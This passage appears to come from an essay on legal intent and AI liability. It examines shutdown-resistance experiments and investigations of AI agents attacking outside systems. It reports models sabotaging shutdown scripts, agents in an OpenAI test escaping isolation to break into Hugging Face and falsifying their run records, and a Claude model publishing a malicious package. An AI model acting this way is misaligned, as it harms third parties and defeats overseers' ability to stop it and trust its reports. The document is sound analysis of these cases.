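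In his example, a delivery drone crosses a city divided into nine squares, from the bottom left to the top right. Intentionally flying over the middle square is a crime. The direct route takes two diagonal moves and is 2 × √2, or about 2.8, units long. A route around the middle takes one move up, one diagonal move and one move to the right, and is 1 + √2 + 1, or about 3.4, units long. If a drone crosses the middle and its value function gave an expected distance of 2.8, it planned to cross there. If the expected distance was 3.4, it planned to go around and the wind blew it off course. A witness on the ground might see the same flight in both cases.

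Ashton also covers oblique intent, which depends on what the drone knows, so the drone can have it even if its value function gives the result no weight. He sees a problem here, because some programs have no model of the world and only react to what they observe, and others may have no way of representing the forbidden result. Such programs could never know that they were going to break the law, and a developer could even give a program a poor model on purpose. Ashton warns that unless courts judge the intent of programs objectively, some programs' designs may protect them and their owners from any successful prosecution.

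Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether the program itself could be guilty. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that two artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized the program along with its purchases. There were people to hold responsible in that case, but the hard cases are those in which a program does something criminal and nobody can identify a person at fault.

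They discuss several ways to make a program eligible for punishment. A court could impute a developer's or owner's intent to the program, as courts impute employees' intent to corporations, but this fails in the hard cases because there is no guilty person whose intent the court could impute. A legislature could create offences that need no intent. Such offences still normally require a voluntary act, which a program without conscious thought may be as unable to perform as a sleepwalker, so the legislature would have to change that requirement or impose special duties on programs.

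The remaining option is to test the program's intent directly. Abbott and Sarch borrow a test from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people who intend a result adjust what they do to make it more likely. In this sense, a self-driving car is aiming at a pedestrian if it follows him when he steps aside, but not if it merely fails to brake. In their harder example, a car hits people to reduce the shadows they cast on the road, because fewer shadows make driving more reliable. Abbott and Sarch suspect that the law would treat the collisions as an intended means. A supporter of the surgeon in the craniotomy case would say that the car aims only at fewer shadows, so the problem of closeness also arises for machines.

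Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing programs would be coherent but unwise. It would require radical changes in the law and might suggest that programs have rights as well as duties. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

### Using the program as evidence about people

Recent proposals mostly try to connect a program's behaviour with the people behind it. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been a simple report of someone's mental state. For example, if a man signs a contract to sell his farm and later says he was joking, a court may hold him to the contract because the buyer reasonably took him seriously. On this view, the useful question is when treating a program's conduct as intentional would help allocate responsibility.

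Gervais and Nay report two experiments on AI agents. In the first, they told an agent to build a working web server and sabotaged the work with missing files, permission errors and other failures. In 50 trials, the agent changed its methods, sometimes including its programming language, but never replaced the goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. They invented budget limits and costs, though nobody had told them to deceive each other.

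In the first result, the agent never changed its goal in 50 trials, but the true rate of change could still be up to about 6%. More importantly, the researchers had given the agent its goal, so its persistence shows that it followed an instruction, not that it had a purpose of its own. The negotiations are closer to the case of the trading program, because the agents found a dishonest method that nobody had asked for. But Gervais and Nay acknowledge that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with little human guidance, so another team should repeat them before a court relies on them.

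Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider five factors: how independently a system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky its setting is. Only independence and persistence are evidence that the system has a goal. A system is no more likely to be pursuing a goal because nobody can explain it or because its users are children. The other factors are reasons for holding somebody liable, and combining all five into a test of intent makes it harder to tell whether a court has found a fact or made a policy choice. Gervais and Nay would accept this, since they think that intent always involves policy choices.

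For crimes, however, they require a guilty person. A company that knows its agents lie in negotiations and uses them anyway may be reckless, and one that deliberately avoids testing its agents may count as knowing what the tests would have shown. The experiments are then evidence of what companies can reasonably expect their systems to do.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, look for evidence of intent in how people built the system. They treat the system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for human intent and look for it in the reward function, the training data and other records of what the system was supposed to achieve. They would then map how the choices of developers, operators and users led to the harm. If a developer rewards a system for getting around copyright protection, that is direct evidence of intent to infringe. If the developer rewards it for keeping users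 engaged "at all costs" and it learns to produce harmful content, that suggests recklessness or negligence.

This works well if the system learned what its developer rewarded, which does not always happen. In the CoinRun experiment, researchers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level. A reward function is good evidence of what the developer wanted but much weaker evidence of what the system is pursuing. If a firm rewarded its trading program only for profit, the reward function would show that the firm wanted profit, as every trading firm does. The prosecution would still need evidence that the firm knew about the spoofing or ignored the risk of it.

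Mukherjee and Chang also describe who may be blamed when prosecutors cannot connect a system to its designers. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The table applies the proposals to the firm whose program learned to spoof.

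| Approach | What the other side must prove | What the law presumes | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coscia* | A person intended to cancel the orders when placing them | Nothing | That person |
| Ayres and Balkin | Spoofing was foreseeable, and the people responsible took too little care | The program intended to spoof | The people and companies that built or used it |
| Ashton | The program's value function favoured spoofing, or it knew that spoofing was almost certain | Nothing, unless courts adopt an objective test | The owner, or the program if it becomes a legal person |
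| Abbott and Sarch's direct test | The program adjusted its conduct to make the result more likely | Breaking the law without a defence shows too little regard for others | The program in theory, but they would pursue people instead |
| Gervais and Nay | Enough of the five factors, and for a crime a person's own fault | Nothing fixed, but a court may infer the worst if the firm cannot explain its system | Developers, operators and users, according to their roles |
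| Mukherjee and Chang | What the system was built to achieve, and whose choices led to the harm | The built-in goal reflects the will of the people who set it | Whoever made those choices |

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure intent-like behaviour before any harm occurs. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, and require closer human supervision as the average rises. Liability would stay with people. They have not yet validated the score, and the simple average can mislead. A system with no foresight but full marks on everything else would average 3.2, in the second-highest of their five levels. The score also describes a system's general capacities, so a court could not use it to decide whether the system aimed at a particular harm.

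### Strict liability under another name

A presumption of intent normally concerns a fact that may be true or false in a given case. Georgia's presumption can be false for a man whose gun went off by accident, and Singapore's can be false for an addict who bought drugs in bulk for his own use. If programs have no intentions, as Ayres and Balkin believe, the presumption they propose is false for every program, and no one can rebut it by showing that a particular program lacked intent, because every program lacks it. Critics could therefore say that the presumption is strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and should be called that.

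The objection is too broad in one respect, because strict liability can cover harm that nobody could have foreseen, whereas this presumption covers only reasonable and foreseeable consequences. The rule for people is narrower still. Suppose a firm tests its trading program thoroughly, finds no sign of spoofing and monitors it daily, but the program spoofs anyway. If the firm only has to take reasonable care, it is not liable, so the rule resembles negligence more than strict liability.

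But Ayres and Balkin also compare programs to employees, and an employer is liable for what its employees do at work even if it was careful. If a court presumed that the program intended to spoof and held the firm responsible for it as for an employee, the firm would be liable despite its precautions, and the objection would be correct. A 2023 Senate bill that Ayres and Balkin cite was clearer about the effect of precautions. It would have made people liable for certain violations of securities law involving AI without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill did not become law.

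The fiction could be defended as useful because many statutes require intent, and a legislature would otherwise have to rewrite each of them. This argument is reasonable for civil claims, where the result is usually that a company pays, but much weaker for crimes. The penalty for spoofing assumes a deliberate wrong, and a manager who trained a program carelessly has not committed one. A legislature could create a lesser offence of running such a program carelessly. But under *Sandstrom*, a court could not tell jurors to presume from the program's trades that its owner intended to cancel the orders.

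If programs can have goals in a functional sense, a presumption of intent can be right or wrong about whether a program's behaviour was organised to bring about the result. It will often be wrong. When a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime, damage to that person's reputation is foreseeable, but usually nothing suggests that the chatbot was working towards it. The presumption would therefore have to be rebuttable, and the company could use its logs and test results to show what the program was pursuing. It would be fairer to place that burden on a company with those records than on an addict who has to prove what he planned to do with his heroin. It would also give companies a reason to keep good records.

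Recent law has dealt with the problem more directly. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and nobody has to presume that the system intended anything. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case against a chatbot company, a federal court in Florida allowed a product-liability claim to proceed. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the court distinguished the chatbot's design from the content of its output, so the claim could proceed without a finding about what the chatbot intended.

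## Tests in which AI models resisted shutdown

A legislature that presumed intent in AI systems would be deciding who pays for harm, while researchers who test these systems want to know what goal a system is pursuing, because that affects what it will do next. In 2025, a series of experiments seemed to show some language models trying to stay switched on.

### A shutdown script and some maths problems

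*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) describes experiments that Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave each model a set of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would be shut down. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown script.

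OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 3 of 100 runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini complied every time, but o3 and two other OpenAI models, o4-mini and codex-mini, still sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without the instruction.

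Futurism reported that o3 had sabotaged the mechanism "to ensure that it would stay online". Under this reading, every act of resisting shutdown has the same goal, self-preservation. The reasoning is like that of the maxim about natural consequences. Disabling the script keeps the computer running, so the model must have disabled it in order to keep running. But disabling the script also let the model finish the maths problems, which the researchers had asked it to do.

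Palisade treated self-preservation as one hypothesis among several. When its researchers warned the models that they would "never run again" after a shutdown, every model resisted substantially more often. This could mean that the models preferred to survive or were playing a role. Palisade thought they had probably recognised the warning as fiction. When it asked models to explain their behaviour, they often said they had needed to finish the task, but one falsely claimed that the developer had told it to override the shutdown.

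### Saying which instruction comes first

Later in July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published a re-examination, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. In their version of the test, a model had to run a command repeatedly to receive maths tasks, then submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, the model learned that running it again would shut down the machine. If it followed its instructions and did so, it could never submit its answers.

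Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately ran the command again. They counted it as a failure if the model first saved its work or looked through the files, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as a failure. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
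| The model must comply if it receives a shutdown message | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers also tried the last three versions on o3 and o4-mini, with samples of 500, and neither model resisted. They concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. The user had asked for the maths and told the model to allow a shutdown, without saying which mattered more. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second version, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress.

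The last version is the best evidence against a survival drive, because a model with such a drive would have just as much reason to resist after submitting its answers. The third version is harder to interpret because it changed two things. Gemini had sometimes run no command, apparently to accept the shutdown, but the strict definition counted this as a failure. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model how to comply. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accepted that a mild preference for survival was still possible.

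### Palisade's later results

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, but codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts.

Schlatter and colleagues later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% only when they said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

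Ambiguity explains the results for o3 and GPT-5 well, but not the 67% for Grok 4, because that instruction left little doubt about what to do. The later fall to 2% is also hard to explain if Grok 4 had a strong drive to survive. It may instead have given a lot of weight to finishing tasks. Palisade's researchers say they never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and they agree with Nanda that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour.

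Developers train reasoning models on tasks that a program can grade automatically, and a reader of Palisade's July report suspected that the models were acting as if they were still being graded. To test this, the reader rewrote the instructions so that, once a shutdown notice arrived, a model could earn points only by being shut down. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted shutdown and codex-mini resisted once. When the reader added a warning much like Palisade's "never run again", the models resisted in 0% to 2% of runs. The reader had adjusted the wording of the instructions while testing them on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the most informative.

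### Staying on as a means

In the comments on Google DeepMind's re-examination, another reader objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. A model that prevents a shutdown to finish its maths, the reader argued, has worked out that staying on helps it reach its goal. Staying on would help with almost any goal, a pattern theorists call instrumental convergence. On this view, clear instructions outweighed the model's reasoning but did not remove it, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful means a model might find.

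One author replied that the results showed only narrow reasoning about one task and were not evidence that training had given the models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The reader answered that the narrow reasoning was the worrying part, because a more capable model would apply it to more tasks.

Both sides are partly right, because a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths does have staying on as a goal, but only as a means, just as a man who shoots someone to inherit a house wants the death only as a means. A model that values survival as an end will resist shutdown even when it has nothing left to do, whereas one that values it only as a means will resist only while it has unfinished work. That is a few minutes for a model solving a few maths problems, but an AI agent running a long project would nearly always have unfinished work.

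### Changing one circumstance

Investigators can use Rajamanoharan and Nanda's approach for other acts. They list the goals that could have produced the act, look for a circumstance in which those goals would lead to different behaviour, then change only that circumstance and rerun the test. The CoinRun researchers did this when they moved the coin.

*Why did my model do that?*, a project that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised, applies the method to a more complicated case. The language model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. While reading the company's files, it found that the main client was using the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs it added a warning to the email, perhaps because of ethical concerns, legal risks or a wish to protect the investors.

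When the researchers replaced the file with a harmless one, the warnings stopped. Removing only the ethically troubling content reduced them to 35%, a much larger effect than any other single change had. Kimi also seemed to respond to who had money at stake. It gave a warning in 88% of runs when the email was addressed to the company's board, compared with 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but once the researchers had removed several stronger reasons, it reduced the warnings from 18% to 13%. Changing one circumstance at a time can therefore miss a cause that a stronger one hides.

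A laboratory can start the same model a thousand times from the same point, with no memory of earlier runs, and change one sentence of the prompt. A court cannot use this method. The Berlin judges could not return H. to the end of the bend without a race to win and see whether he braked. They could look at his earlier races, but he had driven far more slowly in those.

The method still relies on the assumption that a model acts sensibly in pursuit of its goals, since behaviour alone does not determine a goal. It can also be hard to tell what a change in wording means to the model. A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In the version where Gemini was told in advance that it had to comply, it wondered in 89% of its non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

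### Larger tests and newer models

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used the method on a much larger scale at the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would not want. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. The researchers independently varied 12 circumstances, including whether the model faced a threat and whether its goals conflicted with the humans' goals. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

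They also warned that the way researchers choose a scenario's wording can mislead them. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and find that the model misbehaves less. The threat's removal may not be why. Almost any change might have had the same effect, because the researchers had selected wording that happened to work with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing their wording on random combinations of circumstances. The risk is less of a concern for Palisade's first result, since its researchers say they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt.

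Giving a model an explicit goal, or putting its goals in conflict with the humans' goals, multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5, which would turn a rate of 10% into about 14%. Threats had less consistent effects. It made little difference whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. This is some evidence that the models were not mainly calculating consequences, although they may not have noticed this detail.

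UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, says the results support the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflected genuine misalignment. The paper itself, however, says it offers no direct evidence on such deeper questions. In one scenario, for example, the "misbehaviour" of recent Claude models often consisted of asking the user for clarification before sending an urgent email.

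Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether seven models, including several released in 2026, would comply with shutdown requests. They took records of partly completed programming tasks, inserted a request to stop and observed what each model did next. The models could check whether the request carried a trusted operator's signature. Across 63,000 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3% of tests on each of the three sets of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks.

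In earlier runs of the same command-line tasks, when the models could not check the request, Qwen's resistance rate was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23%, compared with 0% for Fable 5 when it could check. A model that ignores an unsigned request may be guarding against a forged one. To test this, the researchers hid stop requests, which the models should have ignored, in files that they read as part of their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Qwen could seem to be resisting control if judged only by the first result, or admirably careful if judged only by the second.

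Caution does not explain every failure. In tests using recorded conversations with software developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models cited unfinished work. When told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But in 18.5% of the failures in these conversations, the model agreed to stop and then chose the command for postponing, which looks more like confusion than resistance. The researchers blocked the models' commands, so the tests do not show whether any model would have sabotaged a shutdown.

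Another test changes only the model's stake in the outcome. As *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes it, Migliarini and colleagues ask a model to decide whether newer software should replace an older system. The model is the older system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it invents costs of switching when its place is at risk but dismisses the same costs when it would benefit, it appears to be favouring itself. This is better evidence of self-preservation than a simple refusal to stop. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which makes a small model choose between "keep" and "stop", warns that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive or intention.

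### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, is repeating the mistakes of earlier research on apes. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had measured how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

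Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and having no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They point out that in the widely repeated story of GPT-4 tricking a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model.

They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing" when the experiments do not establish the mental states these words imply. A language model can play many characters without becoming them, as an actor can convincingly play a gangster.

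They think shutdown tests often give a model two contradictory instructions and then describe its wavering in alarming terms. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would see a threat to humanity. This is a fair objection to inferring a survival drive, and Google DeepMind's control, in which the shutdown came after the task, supports it. But unlike a model that recommends the wrong dessert, a model that rewrites a shutdown script removes a safeguard its operator may need, whatever the model's goal is.

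The complaint about anecdotes also fits the TaskRabbit story better than Palisade's experiments, which counted results over many runs. Those experiments had a different weakness, because several possible goals would have led to the same count.

### Presuming the worst

Some people would presume a dangerous goal anyway, because overlooking one could be catastrophic. The ratio *r* from the drug example can compare the two errors here too. It is now how much worse it is to treat a harmless model as dangerous than to treat a dangerous one as harmless. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the presumption does less harm when

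*p* / (1 − *p*) > *r*

Under Blackstone's ratio, *r* is 10, so a court needs a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, to convict. If overlooking a dangerous model is 1,000 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, *r* is 0.001, and a probability just above 0.1% is enough to restrict the model. Wrongly restricting a model also sends no one to prison, although its developer and users lose something.

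Summerfield and colleagues reply that people who adjust their assessment of the evidence to suit the stakes risk groupthink and confirmation bias. This is a good reason to keep *p* and *r* separate. The stakes affect how much evidence a developer needs before acting, but they do not make a survival drive more likely. Like a judge applying a presumption of law, a developer can act as if a model were dangerous without believing it. The developer might keep o3 away from its shutdown script because of a small probability that o3 wants to survive, but would need much better evidence to announce that it does.

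How strongly the argument supports a precaution also depends on the precaution's drawbacks. Thorstad argues that some technical designs for guaranteeing shutdown impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models perform much worse. He also notes that Palisade's later study involved a single task in which no model could cause significant harm. A precaution with few drawbacks, such as an off switch that the model cannot reach, makes sense even if the model is only confused. The case for precautions with greater drawbacks depends more on what caused the behavior. As *Why did my model do that?* points out, a coding agent that puts a bug in the software that monitors it may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and the two need different fixes.

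A presumption based on resisting shutdown would also miss some dangerous models. A model that wanted to survive and suspected it was being tested might comply until the test ended. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on their test. The presumption would also apply to o3 and GPT-5, even though they almost always complied once they had a clear instruction. Where the presumption wrongly presumes intent, developers can correct the error by making it rebuttable and rerunning the test with one circumstance changed, which is much cheaper than a trial.

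## The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The researchers who ran the shutdown tests could choose the circumstances and repeat the tests. Investigators of a real incident have to start from the records it left, as a court does.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving it had got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its private data. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

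The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the early explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. This fits what they did, since they were taking a test, many were stuck, and they broke into a place where solutions might be stored.

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

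### Why the answers were not enough

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible by mistake. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have submitted those flags and stopped.

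The agents carried on because they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how the scorer evaluated flags.

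As in the example of the woman and her umbrella, the explanation depends on what the agents believed. Someone who knew how the scorer really worked, and assumed the agents knew too, would have had no reason to suspect this motive.

Some of the evidence for it does not depend on the agents' explanations. They kept working after they had the flags. Some also risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which would make no sense for an agent that only wanted a solution to its own task. One of the main organisers hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as expected if the attack was only a means.

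An AI model also classified the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
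| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have expressed both of the first two reasons, so the early explanation had some basis. When the AI model chose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. But an agent could want the records for what they revealed about the scorer, so the two reasons are hard to separate. The investigators also had no time to check the classifications in detail.

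The figures do not support a single motive for all the agents either. As in the genocide cases, those who organise a campaign may have different purposes from those who join it. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. The agent that became a leading coordinator wrote that even records of failed attempts "could have novel exploration".

On either explanation, the agents intended to break into Hugging Face, because they chose the break-in as a means to an end. The explanations differ on what that end was, which matters for predicting what the agents would do next. An agent that wants answers can stop when it has them, but one trying to satisfy an imagined inspector may continue for as long as it expects to fail the inspection. The second kind of agent also has a reason to falsify the record of its actions, and at least 20% of the agents expressed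 clear interest in doing that. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, never people.

### What the agents knew about the attack

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but that its task was impossible, and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. They based this on a sample of only 10 to 30 transcripts (records of what each agent wrote and did), so there may have been exceptions among the 700.

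This knowledge rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the agent that had asked obeyed. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

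The veto shows that the agents could recognise a limit and keep to it, so it is hard to explain the attack by saying that they had no concept of unauthorised conduct. Strangely, they were willing to break into a company's systems but not to send a polite email, and the investigation does not establish why.

### Six days with the records

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, which are the reasoning a language model writes before it acts or answers. They also had a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

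The investigators checked how complete their records were. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, so OpenAI supplied more. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely or certain author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

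The investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. Its summary may well be too charitable about the attacking agents' motives, especially since some of those agents were copies of the same model.

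OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. It limited quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They said that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that this had affected some of their judgement calls.

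The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which is the most serious gap in the evidence about motive. They could read what the model had done, but could not change one circumstance and see whether it acted differently. An obvious test would have been to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer checked only the flag. If the investigators are right about the motive, agents that already had the flag should then have submitted it and left Hugging Face alone. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

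### What a chain of thought can prove

The Hugging Face agents wrote their reasoning before and during the attack, as part of deciding what to do. Courts rarely have this kind of evidence. Smith said that he only wanted to shake the constable off, but he was explaining himself after the constable's death and had a reason to make his intention sound less serious. The agents tried to falsify records of their actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts at all. This suggests that they were not writing to impress an investigator.

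An agent that believed the attack was part of its task would be unlikely to write that the user had not authorised it, so that admission is strong evidence that the agent knew the attack was not part of its task. A statement such as "this is only a simulation" is much weaker evidence of innocence, since an agent may write it because it believes it or because it needs an excuse.

An agent's failure to mention an aim in its reasoning is even weaker evidence. Anthropic, which has used chains of thought to investigate its own models, says that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. In an invented example, an agent trying to deceive people mentions this in its reasoning 30% of the time, and an agent without that aim never mentions it. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention the aim, the odds that it has the aim fall only to 70% of what they were.

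The finding that the agents hardly ever reasoned about deceiving humans is reassuring, but it is much less secure than the finding that they knew the attack was outside their task. If ten agents had the aim of deceiving humans and each independently left it out of its chain of thought 70% of the time, all ten would do so only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the time. But most of the Hugging Face agents were copies of one model. If that model had a habit of leaving such thoughts out, all of its copies would probably share it, and 700 chains of thought could be little better evidence than one.

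### Whether Claude believed its targets were real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find a flag in a simulated environment. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the real internet.

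When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this explanation on Claude's chains of thought. In September it withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, and it usually described signs that the internet was real as part of a very elaborate exercise.

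Anthropic's researchers first checked whether the model could recognise those signs. They showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise real systems, but something about its situation kept it from doing so.

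They then edited the record of the incident, adding stronger signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, and let the model continue from there. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If its belief in the simulation had allowed it to act, weakening that belief should have stopped it more often.

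Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when the researchers removed all doubt. When a line in the record stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. This test resembles Frank's question from the Berlin case, whether someone would still have acted if he had been certain of the harm. Mythos 5 was willing to act when real harm was likely but mostly not when it was certain, which fits Anthropic's description of the behaviour as reckless better than it fits a wish to do harm.

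The test has a weakness. Each run began in the middle of the original record, so the model may simply have continued what it was already doing. Anthropic found signs of this. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when the reminder came right before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

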